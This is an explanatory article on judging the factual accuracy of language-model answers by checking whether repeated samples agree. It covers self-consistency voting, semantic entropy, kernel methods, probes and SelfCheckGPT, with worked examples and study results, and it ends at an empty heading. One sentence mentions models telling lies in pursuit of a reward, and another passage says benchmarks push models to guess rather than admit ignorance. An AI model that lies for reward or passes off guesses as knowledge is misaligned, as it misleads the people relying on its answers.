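# Judging the factual accuracy of AI answers by checking their consistency

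## What a consistency check is and why agreement may indicate truth

A consistency check judges a language model's answer by how well it agrees with other answers to the same question or an equivalent one. The check does not require an encyclopedia, search engine or expert, so people can use it on questions whose true answers they do not know. They mainly use it to catch hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported.

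*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One of them is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the correct answer is Michio Sugeno. A consistency check might put this question to a model ten times, each time in a fresh conversation. If all ten replies name Sugeno, the check passes the answer as probably right. If three replies name Sugeno, two name another engineer, and the remaining five name five other people, the most common answer appears in only three of the ten replies, so the check flags it as unreliable even though it is correct. If all ten replies name the same wrong person, the check passes a false answer.

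Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give two real cases in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn, but the disagreement among the three answers is enough to show that the model was guessing. They also asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is one, but the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. This slight variation might raise some suspicion, but any vote among the answers would have picked a wrong number.

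### Sampling and the vocabulary of checks

A model can give different answers to the same question because chance affects which words it produces. It builds an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and each complete answer is a sample. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0, it takes the most likely token each time, so the model nearly always repeats its answer, although Liu notes in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) that outputs can vary even under nominally deterministic settings. Almost any answer would pass a consistency check at temperature 0, so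 people draw the comparison samples at a higher temperature.

Some hallucinations change when the question is asked again, and others don't. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the word confabulation for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The paper distinguishes confabulations from cases where a model is wrong every time, for instance because its training text contained a common misconception. Such a repeated wrong answer is called a self-consistent error, a term that *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) credits to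 Tan and colleagues. Consistency checks can help detect confabulations, but they miss self-consistent errors because the answers don't vary.

To count agreement, a program has to decide when two answers mean the same thing, even if their wording differs, as with "Paris" and "It's Paris". Many methods therefore test for entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers share a meaning if each entails the other. Developers train natural language inference (NLI) models to recognise entailment. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings, also relies on it. Long answers need further work because they can be partly right, as when a biography gives the correct birthplace but the wrong prize. One remedy is to extract atomic claims, which are short statements of one fact each, and check them separately.

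Most of these techniques can run as black-box methods, which use only a model's text output and ignore its token probabilities and internal states. This is useful because the companies that sell access to models often withhold everything except the text. Manakul, Liusie and Gales designed *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) for this situation. It compares the sentences of a long answer with further answers sampled from the model.

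Tests of these detectors often report two scores. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC-PR is the area under a curve that plots precision (how many of the flagged answers are really wrong) against recall (how many of the wrong answers the detector flags). The AUC-PR score for random guessing equals the share of the data that the detector is trying to find, so an AUC-PR figure is easy to misread without that share. In the data of Manakul and colleagues, 1,392 of 1,908 sentences contained some inaccuracy, so random flagging would score 72.96 out of 100 at finding inaccurate sentences and 27.04 at finding accurate ones. A score of 75 would be barely better than guessing for inaccurate sentences but very good for accurate ones.

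### Choosing an answer and judging one

One use of agreement is to pick an answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues proposed this in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), for problems where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Their procedure, self-consistency decoding, samples many lines of reasoning (40 in the main experiments), compares only the final answers, and returns the most common one, even if it falls short of a majority.

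One of their problems is to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, one after 20 miles and the other 15 miles before the end. When Google's PaLM-540B took the most likely token at each step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and another by locating the second stop at mile 45. The hypothesis behind the method is that correct solutions tend to agree on an answer more than incorrect ones do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the model's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

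The other use, the consistency check proper, is to judge whether an answer is true. Wang and colleagues noticed that accuracy tended to be higher when more of the samples agreed with the winning answer, and suggested that low agreement could serve as a warning. While a vote always produces an answer, even if only three of ten samples agree on it, a check produces a score, and someone has to decide what score is good enough.

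The two uses also fail differently. Voting can help only when a model's samples disagree, and strong models' samples disagree less and less. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models gave the same answer in all five samples on 92–97% of 77 official questions from the US law school admission test. They repeated their few errors in all five, so a vote could not have corrected them and a check could not have detected them. Samples vary more on harder questions. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports majority-vote accuracy of 78.4% across three models with 16 responses per question, although the right answer appeared among the 16 in 87.7% of cases. When the right answer loses such a vote, voting fails, but a check may still detect a problem because the samples disagree.

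### From training data to agreement

The usual argument that agreement may indicate truth starts from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. Manakul and colleagues give the example of "Lionel Messi is a", after which "footballer" gets a high probability and "carpenter" a tiny one, presumably because Messi appears often in the training text. After "John Smith is a", no continuation stands out. By this argument, the better the training text covers a fact, the more concentrated the model's distribution of answers. People outside the company may be unable to see that distribution, but they can infer its shape by sampling repeatedly, because samples agree more when the distribution is more concentrated.

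Agreement among sampled answers shows that the model puts most of its probability on one answer. To conclude that this answer is true, one must also assume, often without saying so, that the training text is mostly right about the matter and that the model learned it properly. Taking more samples cannot test either assumption.

There is good evidence that models are more accurate on facts that appear more often in their training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the training text and the probability that checkpoints of the open model OLMo recalled it correctly. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a small model was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answer appeared in more than fifty training documents as on questions whose answer appeared in one to five.

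The evidence linking poor coverage in the training data to scattered answers is less direct. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compares a model's next-token probabilities with the frequencies in its training text. Where the two matched poorly, the input tended to be rarer, and the model tended to be highly uncertain rather than confidently wrong. This fits the argument, but it concerns single tokens rather than whole answers to factual questions.

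Wei and colleagues tested the whole argument by asking models each SimpleQA question 100 times at temperature 1 and comparing how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right. In every model, more frequent answers were more accurate. OpenAI's o1-preview was roughly calibrated, meaning that the two rates were about equal. An answer that appeared in 70% of its samples, for example, was right about 70% of the time.

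*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of where such calibration comes from. Suppose that on some class of questions a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from that answer would improve the model's predictions of its training text. Training should already have made this easy improvement, provided the model can estimate from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. The paper reports more than 650 experiments with 50 samples per question. Nearly all the base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones.

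However, few people use base models. Developers turn them into assistants through post-training, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of accurate prediction of text. The argument from prediction then no longer applies, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that many such models were overconfident, repeating the same answers more than their accuracy warranted. Writing out the reasoning also made calibration worse. On grade-school maths, it made base models underconfident, as the right answer was almost always the most common one, but only by a small margin.

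The breakdown is not universal, since o1-preview had gone through post-training and still did well on SimpleQA. But Ding found a clear instance of it in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), an audit of 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the full model's samples agreed with its majority answer 89% of the time on average, against 82% for the smaller "mini" version. Yet the full model was, if anything, slightly less accurate, with majority answers that were right 48% of the time against mini's 52%. Agreement still predicted correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but the rank correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, which is rather weak for most purposes.

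### Why rare facts produce errors

Kalai and colleagues claim that a model that fits its training text well must make some errors, even if every sentence in that text is true.

The proof turns the model into a classifier of plausible statements, some valid and some erroneous. The classifier labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that seldom generated errors would classify well, so where classification is hard, the model must also generate errors. Its rate of generated errors is at least about twice its rate of classification mistakes, less some correction terms. Birthdays are especially hard to classify because no pattern connects a person to a date, so a model that never saw someone's birthday in training cannot tell it from the 364 other dates.

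How many such facts are there? The authors borrow an estimator from Alan Turing: the share of observations that have turned up exactly once in a collection approximates the chance that the next one will be new. Einstein's birthday appears many times in a large body of text, while a private person's may appear once, in an obituary. Write *sr* for the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once, *N* for the number of training examples, |*E*| for the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, and *δ* for the model's miscalibration. Then, with probability of at least 99%,

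error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

If 20% of birthday facts appear once and there are, say, 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about two percentage points, so a calibrated base model would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Miao and Kearns simulated this relation in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) and found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that occur once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples also halved hallucination in some cases but worsened calibration, which fits the role of *δ* in the formula.

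The theorem bounds the total probability of error, but a consistency check also depends on whether that probability falls on one wrong date or is spread over three hundred, which the theorem does not determine. Calibration presumably helps here, since a calibrated model has no basis for strongly favouring one unknown date over the rest, and its guesses should scatter as the three birthdays did. Other causes of error listed in the paper can produce the same mistake in every sample. A model may copy a falsehood that its training text repeats, or it may be ill-suited to a task, as DeepSeek-V3 was to counting letters, because it processes DEEPSEEK in chunks of several letters. (The same company's reasoning model R1, which spells the word out first, gets the count right.) The theory therefore supports consistency checks for rare, arbitrary facts, and gives little reason to expect much of them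 elsewhere.

The way models are tested helps explain why they make the guesses that a consistency check is meant to catch. A model that doesn't know a person's birthday could answer "I don't know". But nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a developer who optimises for them ends up with a model that guesses.

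### How much a unanimous answer is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much agreement can raise confidence in an answer. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. When it is right, its samples are unanimous 90% of the time, which makes 720 unanimous right answers. When it is wrong, they are unanimous 20% of the time, which makes 40 unanimous wrong answers. Of the 760 unanimous answers, 720 are right, or about 95%. The chance of error is therefore about 5% for a unanimous answer, compared with 20% for answers overall.

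If wrong answers are instead unanimous 60% of the time and everything else stays the same, there are 120 unanimous wrong answers, and 720 of the 840 unanimous answers, about 86%, are correct. The same ten matching replies now justify much less confidence, and a reader can't tell the two cases apart from the replies alone.

In terms of odds, the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of the two unanimity rates. Starting from 4 to 1, a ratio of 90/20 gives 18 to 1, and a ratio of 90/60 gives only 6 to 1. The starting odds matter just as much, as a harder set of questions shows:

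| Share of all answers that are right | Unanimous answers right, if wrong answers are unanimous 20% of the time | Unanimous answers right, if wrong answers are unanimous 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 86% |
| 40% | 75% | 50% |

A consistency check needs no reference source, but working out how far to trust its result does, because the accuracy and unanimity rates have to be measured on questions with known answers. Such measurements cover most of the range in the table and go beyond it. With eight candidate answers per question, *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that 13.4%, 17.7% and 22.3% of unanimous answers were wrong on three medical benchmarks. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, the figure was 79.0%. Unanimity may still have been informative there, but on questions that hard, only a very high ratio would have made an answer trustworthy. For legal documents,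 *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports accuracies between 80% and 92%, depending on the model, on items that received twelve identical answers. In Ding's audit, 48% of GPT-4.1's GPQA answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong, which is close to the worst cell of the table.

### What more samples add

Asking a model the same question more times gives a more precise estimate of how often it gives each answer. If a model gives some answer with probability 70%, the share measured from ten samples will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, from a hundred samples by 5, and from a thousand by 1.5. But more samples don't change the underlying distribution, which was set in training. If the model's most likely answer is false, a larger sample will only show more precisely how often the model gives it.

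Liu works this out for yes/no questions. If a single sample is right with probability *q*, a majority vote among three samples is right with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³. Voting therefore raises a probability of 0.6 to 0.648 and lowers one of 0.4 to 0.352. As the number of votes grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 if *q* is above one half and 0 if it is below.

Shared errors also limit how much extra votes help. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that when the votes of *n* voters correlate at a level *γ*, their vote share is only as stable as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*) independent voters. At *γ* = 0.1, the vote share of a thousand voters is about as stable as that of ten independent voters. Samples from a single model all come from the same training, so they go wrong together on questions where that training misleads the model.

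Average accuracy does not show how serious this is for a given model. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time on yes/no questions. One gets the same 80% of questions right in every sample and the rest wrong in every sample. Its samples always agree, so a consistency check cannot detect its errors. The other has an 80% chance of being right on any question each time it is sampled. A vote among many of its samples is almost always correct, and a check would catch nearly every wrong answer, because about four in five of the other samples would contradict it. Liu shows that, given a set of questions with known answers, two samples per question are enough to tell these models apart by measuring how often one sample of a pair is right and the other wrong.

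## Tests on short answers: measuring disagreement in meaning

Yes/no answers are easy to compare, but most questions allow many wordings of the same answer. A program that compares only the wording would treat "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as three different answers, even though they agree. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how widely they spread across the groups. Researchers who propose new checks for short answers usually compare them with semantic entropy.

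### From wordings to meanings

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more outcomes. The simplest way to apply it to a language model is to treat every distinct string of words as a separate outcome. Farquhar and colleagues call this naive entropy. They asked Llama 2 Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, which construction sector covers refineries, power generation and mills. The sampled answers all named the industrial sector, but each used a different sentence, so naive entropy wrongly marked the answer as a confabulation.

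To compute semantic entropy, a program first samples several answers to the question, usually ten, at temperature 1. It then compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing cluster. The answer joins a cluster if the two entail each other, and starts a new one if it matches none. The comparison includes the question because "Paris" is not a complete claim by itself, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris." Either a small NLI model or a general-purpose language model can be used to test entailment. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

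The last step is to compute the entropy over the clusters. The probability of an answer *s* to a question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the probability of a cluster *c* is the sum over the answers in it:

*P*(*c* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *x*), summed over the answers *s* in *c*

Semantic entropy is then

SE(*x*) = −Σ *P*(*c* | *x*) ln *P*(*c* | *x*), summed over the clusters *c*

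Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so the program uses only the sampled answers and rescales the cluster probabilities to add up to 1. It also averages the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens instead of adding them, since long answers would otherwise get tiny probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues concede that this adjustment has little theoretical justification, though it has worked in practice.

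Where a company withholds token probabilities, a discrete version of the formula replaces *P*(*c* | *x*) with *n*/*M*, the number of sampled answers in the cluster divided by the number of samples. This makes semantic entropy a black-box method. Suppose that ten answers fall into clusters of 7, 2 and 1. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

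in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30.

The two versions can differ when there are few samples. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.2 and "Lyon" with 0.1, and each turns up once in three samples. The discrete version counts two answers for Paris and one for Lyon, which gives an entropy of 0.64. The weighted version adds the two Paris probabilities to get 0.7, rescales 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.875 and 0.125, and gives 0.38.

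An even split between two answers gives a score of 0.69, lower than the 0.80 above, even though each answer has only half the samples and the leading answer above had seven in ten. Ten samples can never give a score above 2.30, so they cannot distinguish a model that is choosing among twenty birthdays from one that is choosing among 365. Each question gets one score, whichever answer is being judged. In the tests below, that answer is usually an extra one, sampled at a temperature of 0.1, and it gets the same score whether its meaning matches the cluster of seven or the cluster of one.

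### The 2024 test

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models: Llama 2 Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon Instruct (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral Instruct (7 billion). They drew 400 test questions from each of five datasets. TriviaQA has trivia questions, SQuAD has general-knowledge questions written about Wikipedia passages, BioASQ covers the life sciences, NQ-Open has real Google queries, and SVAMP has elementary arithmetic word problems. They withheld the passages that came with some questions, because the models made too few errors to study when given them. The models answered in single sentences, and the researchers used GPT-4 to check whether each answer matched the reference.

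They compared semantic entropy with naive entropy and two methods that use labelled examples. For P(True), they prompted the model with its own sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples, then asked it whether the main answer was true. The score is the probability that the model gives to "true". Embedding regression trains a simple classifier to predict correctness from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

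| Method | Information required | Mean AUROC over 30 pairs of model and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten samples, with or without token probabilities | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Ten samples and some labelled examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Ten samples with token probabilities | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | Hidden states and 400 labelled examples | 0.687 |

The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. The discrete version did about as well as the weighted one, so users who see only text lose little. Embedding regression did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it has no training step.

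A system can also use the score to decide which questions to refuse. Farquhar and colleagues ranked the questions by entropy, removed those with the highest scores, and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy averaged over all possible cut-offs was higher with semantic entropy than with any of the other methods.

They then tested longer text. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, and the researchers extracted 150 factual claims and labelled 45 of them false by hand. They checked each claim with questions rather than by regenerating its sentence, because a new sentence might discuss the person's family where the old one discussed their job. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might have answered. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and a program computed the discrete semantic entropy of those answers together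 with the original claim. If more than half of the answers to a question were refusals such as "unknown", the program assigned that question the maximum entropy. The claim's score was the average entropy over its six questions.

The method detected false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly more accurate only after the system had rejected the most suspect 20% of claims. The test was small, though, with 45 false claims about 21 people. The researchers say the main source of mistakes was reconstructed questions that missed the point of a claim.

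### Are most errors confabulations?

Farquhar and colleagues do not intend semantic entropy to catch falsehoods learned from training data, lies that a model tells in pursuit of a reward, or systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. Their AUROC figures still count every wrong answer, whatever its cause, so they regard the figures as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

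They also infer that confabulations are a principal category of error, because semantic entropy outperformed embedding regression. Semantic entropy can detect only errors that vary between samples, while embedding regression can in principle learn to detect any kind. This argument is weak, because the embedding regression classifier may simply have been poor. It had 400 training examples and used only the model's final hidden state.

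Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, trained a similar classifier, or probe, on 700 questions per dataset, using the model's best layer. On TriviaQA, this probe beat semantic entropy for one of four newer models, Qwen3 4B, and tied with it for another. By the original reasoning, confabulations would be a main type of error for Llama but perhaps not for Qwen. The researchers did find many Qwen answers with a semantic entropy of zero, some right and some wrong, and the probe could partly tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

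The AUROC of semantic entropy offers a better test. A wrong answer with zero entropy can never rank as more suspect than a right answer. At best it ties, and a tie counts as half a success. If a share *f* of wrong answers have zero entropy, the AUROC therefore cannot exceed 1 − *f*/2, which means that *f* is at most 2 × (1 − AUROC). For the 2024 test, the limit is 2 × (1 − 0.790), or 42%. On average, then, at least 58% of the wrong answers came from questions on which the samples differed in meaning. The same calculation for the TriviaQA results of Phillips and colleagues gives:

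| Model | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of the probe | Most wrong answers that could have zero entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 23% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 31% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 50% |

At least two thirds of Qwen's errors varied, even though the probe did better on that model. The inference about confabulations therefore holds up fairly well for trivia, with better support than it originally had. It could still be wrong, because a clustering mistake or unstable reasoning can also put answers in different clusters. The limit is much looser for hard questions. On MedicalQA, a set of medical exam questions that the four models answered correctly only 17–23% of the time, semantic entropy scored between 0.648 and 0.772, so up to 46–70% of errors could have had zero entropy.

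### Answers that partly agree

Sorting answers into clusters forces a choice between "same" and "different", but some pairs of answers are neither. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The program put these in separate clusters because the full date entails the year but not the reverse. It therefore flagged a correct answer as a confabulation, an error that naive entropy avoided.

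A looser rule, which the researchers used for the biographies, would fix the example. It puts two answers in the same cluster if one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. But under that rule the program could group "in the 1990s" with either 1998 or 1994, so the clusters would depend on which answer it took first.

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, use degrees of similarity instead. An NLI model compares each pair of answers in both directions, and each comparison adds 1 for entailment, 0.5 for a neutral verdict and 0 for contradiction. These numbers become the weights of links in a network of answers. A formula borrowed from the physics of heat flow then turns the network into a table of similarities, called a kernel, in which two answers also count as similar if other answers connect them. The researchers scale the table so that its diagonal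 adds up to 1, and compute

KLE(*x*) = −Σ *λ* ln *λ*, summed over the eigenvalues *λ* of the table

For two answers with similarity *a*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *a*)/2 and (1 − *a*)/2. The entropy is 0.69 if the answers have nothing in common and 0 if they are identical, the same values that clustering gives. At a similarity of 0.8, which might be right for "1998" and "1 October 1998", it is 0.33. Nikitin and colleagues prove that for any clustering, some kernel gives the same value as semantic entropy, so their measure can express everything that semantic entropy can, and more.

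The method beat semantic entropy and the other baselines in most of the 60 pairs of model and dataset tested. For Llama 2 70B Chat, AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.87 on BioASQ and from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA. For Falcon 40B on Google queries, it fell from 0.78 to 0.76. P(True) also beat semantic entropy on four of the five datasets for the larger Llama model, which reverses the average ranking from the 2024 test. The two studies used different models to judge entailment, and such details may well change how the methods rank.

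Gains on newer models have been smaller. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) compared ten measures on four Llama 3 and Mistral models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Kernel language entropy scored 0.9 to 1.6 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) higher than semantic entropy on the three larger models and 0.8 points lower on the smallest. The paper's own measure lets each answer belong partly to several clusters and uses Rényi entropy, a variant of ordinary entropy that can give less weight to rare meanings. It scored 0.8 to 2.6 points higher than semantic entropy.

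Even that margin may be too high, because Li and Du chose how strongly their measure discounts rare meanings after trying six settings on the smallest model, using the same four datasets as in the main comparison. With a setting close to ordinary entropy, the measure averaged 79.6 on that model, slightly below the 80.1 of plain semantic entropy. Partial membership itself seems to help, since the same method averaged 80.9 with it and 79.4 with hard clusters.

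The number of samples mattered more than any of these refinements. On the smallest model, the average AUROC of Li and Du's measure rose from 72.9 with three samples to 77.5 with five and 80.9 with ten, but using fifty gave no further improvement.

### Avoiding repeated samples

Sampling ten extra answers takes many times more computation per question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, limited this sampling to training. They sampled ten answers to each training question, computed the discrete semantic entropy, and labelled each question as high or low entropy. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the label from a single hidden state of the model. On a new question, the classifier reads one hidden state and needs no further samples. Training it requires no correct answers, since the labels come from how much the model's own answers disagree.

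The probes recovered the high and low labels with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did nearly as well using the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had begun its answer, so a system could decline a question without first answering it. Some of the highest figures, for Llama 2 7B on BioASQ, probably overstate how well the method works. That dataset has many yes/no questions, whose answers can have few different meanings, so recognising the type of question may be enough to predict low entropy.

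To check whether the probes tracked uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues added to each TriviaQA question a passage containing its answer. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data included no questions with passages.

The probes detected wrong answers about as well as classifiers trained directly on correctness when the test questions came from a familiar dataset. On unfamiliar datasets, the probes' AUROC was 2 to 10 points higher, depending on the model. This may be because a classifier trained on correctness learns patterns specific to its dataset, such as which topics the model handles badly.

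However, the probes did not perform as well as full sampling. Phillips and colleagues later found the same ordering on newer models, with semantic entropy averaging 0.826 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.801 for a probe trained on correctness and 0.745 for a semantic entropy probe. Probes also require access to hidden states, so customers of a closed model can't use them.

### Conflicting results on newer models

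The largest recent comparison is much less favourable to semantic entropy. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same prompts, sampled answers and correctness labels for every detector. Averaged over the question-answering datasets, semantic entropy scored 62.5 and 66.0 out of 100 on two Llama 3 models and 59.0 and 58.7 on two Qwen3 models. A probe trained on correctness scored between 74.0 and 81.0. Lexical similarity, which compares the wording of the samples, also beat semantic entropy on all four models. On arithmetic problems with written-out reasoning, semantic entropy scored between 50.9, which is close to guessing, and 61.6. An NLI model may treat two correct solutions as different in meaning when they take different steps.

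*BEACON* (2026) reports a similarly low AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy alone on its benchmark. The best run of a detector that combines semantic entropy with 30 other features, including how stable answers are when the question is reworded, reached 0.825.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Li and Du, who measured an average of 80.7 for semantic entropy on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 62.5 on the same model in *OpenHalDet*. The mix of tasks explains some of the gap. *OpenHalDet*'s average includes multiple-choice questions, where a model has only a few wrong options to choose from, and reading tasks, where a passage may lead every sample to the same mistake. But semantic entropy still scored 75.3 with the same model on a reading task in Li and Du's tests. *OpenHalDet* also used five samples instead of ten, which would lower the score by a few points if sample count affects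 semantic entropy as it affects Li and Du's measure.

Another of Li and colleagues' results suggests that the way they computed semantic entropy partly explains its low scores. On question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 62.5, while a probe trained to predict semantic entropy scored 81.0. A probe can smooth out some noise in its training labels, but a gap of nearly 19 points would mean that the labels were very noisy. The *OpenHalDet* scores are therefore better evidence that semantic entropy depends on how it is implemented than that it fails on newer models. All of these models are also far smaller than the leading commercial systems, which Phillips and colleagues warn may fail in different ways.

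Even with a good AUROC, refusing uncertain questions may not make a system safe enough to use. Ministral 8B answered about half of the BioASQ questions correctly, and semantic entropy detected its errors with an AUROC of 0.811, the best figure for any model on that dataset. Phillips and colleagues tried to reduce the error rate among answered questions to 15% by having the model refuse the most uncertain questions. Semantic entropy alone could not achieve this while leaving a useful share of the questions answered. Once only zero-entropy answers remain, the score cannot rank them. Combining semantic entropy with the correctness probe made a lower error rate possible. For Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy alone was enough to reach the 15% target.

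## Tests on long answers: checking sentences and claims

A paragraph can contain both correct and incorrect claims. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) discusses a short biography of the Bosnian footballer Kenan Hasagić that OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote. The first sentence correctly calls him a Bosnian professional footballer but gives the wrong birth date and calls him a midfielder, when he was a goalkeeper. The last sentence correctly says he played for the national team but puts his debut in 2011 instead of 2003. A reader who learns only that the biography is unreliable still has to check every detail.

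Clustering by meaning also works poorly on whole passages, though it works for short answers. Two biographies of the same person almost never entail each other, since each includes details that the other leaves out, so most passages end up in their own clusters. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, measured the effect on biographies from five models. A confidence score based on the semantic entropy of whole passages had a correlation of only 0.31 to 0.47 with their factual accuracy, depending on the model. When the researchers scored each claim separately and averaged the results, the correlation was 0.56 to 0.73.

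### Five ways to check a sentence

SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, compares each sentence of a passage with *N* samples from the same prompt and scores it, normally between 0 (consistent) and 1 (inconsistent). The researchers tried five ways of comparing them.

BERTScore measures how similar two sentences are by matching up their words' vectors, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent the words. For each sentence in the answer, the program finds the most similar sentence in each sample, averages these similarities, and subtracts the average from 1. This probably misses some wrong details, because "born in 1980" and "born in 1988" have very similar vectors.

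The question-answering method turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions. A separate model answers them from the original passage and then from each sample, and the score rises as more answers differ.

The n-gram method fits a simple statistical model to the words of the samples and the original passage. Its best version scores each sentence by its rarest word alone. For example, if the original gives a birth year that appears in none of the samples, the sentence gets a high score.

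The fourth method uses an NLI model. For a sentence *r* and a sample *Sₙ*, let *z*ₑ and *z*_c be the raw scores that the NLI model gives to entailment and contradiction. Then

*P*(contradiction | *r*, *Sₙ*) = exp(*z*_c) / (exp(*z*ₑ) + exp(*z*_c))

score(*r*) = (1/*N*) Σ *P*(contradiction | *r*, *Sₙ*), summed over the *N* samples

NLI models also have a neutral verdict, for texts that neither support nor contradict a sentence, but this formula leaves it out. Suppose a sample hardly touches on the sentence's topic, so the NLI model gives 90% to neutral, 8% to contradiction and 2% to entailment. The formula divides 8 by 10 and returns 0.8, as if the sample clearly contradicted the sentence.

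The fifth method, prompting, gives a language model one sample and one sentence, and asks whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1, and anything else (N/A) as 0.5. If *xₙ* is the value for sample *n*, then

score(*r*) = (1/*N*) Σ *xₙ*, summed over the *N* samples

Suppose a sentence says that a player's international debut was in 2011, and the judging model checks whether each of four samples supports it. The first sample also gives 2011, so the answer is Yes (0). The second gives 2009, so the answer is No (1). The third never mentions the national team, so the answer is again No (1). For the fourth, the model produces neither word (0.5). The sentence's score is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.625. A sample that omits a detail counts the same as one that contradicts it, so a true detail can get a bad score because most samples leave it out.

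Someone still has to choose a cut-off for this method. Sawczyn and colleagues found that 0.75 worked best on the dataset described next, and the sentence would pass at that cut-off.

### The 2023 experiment

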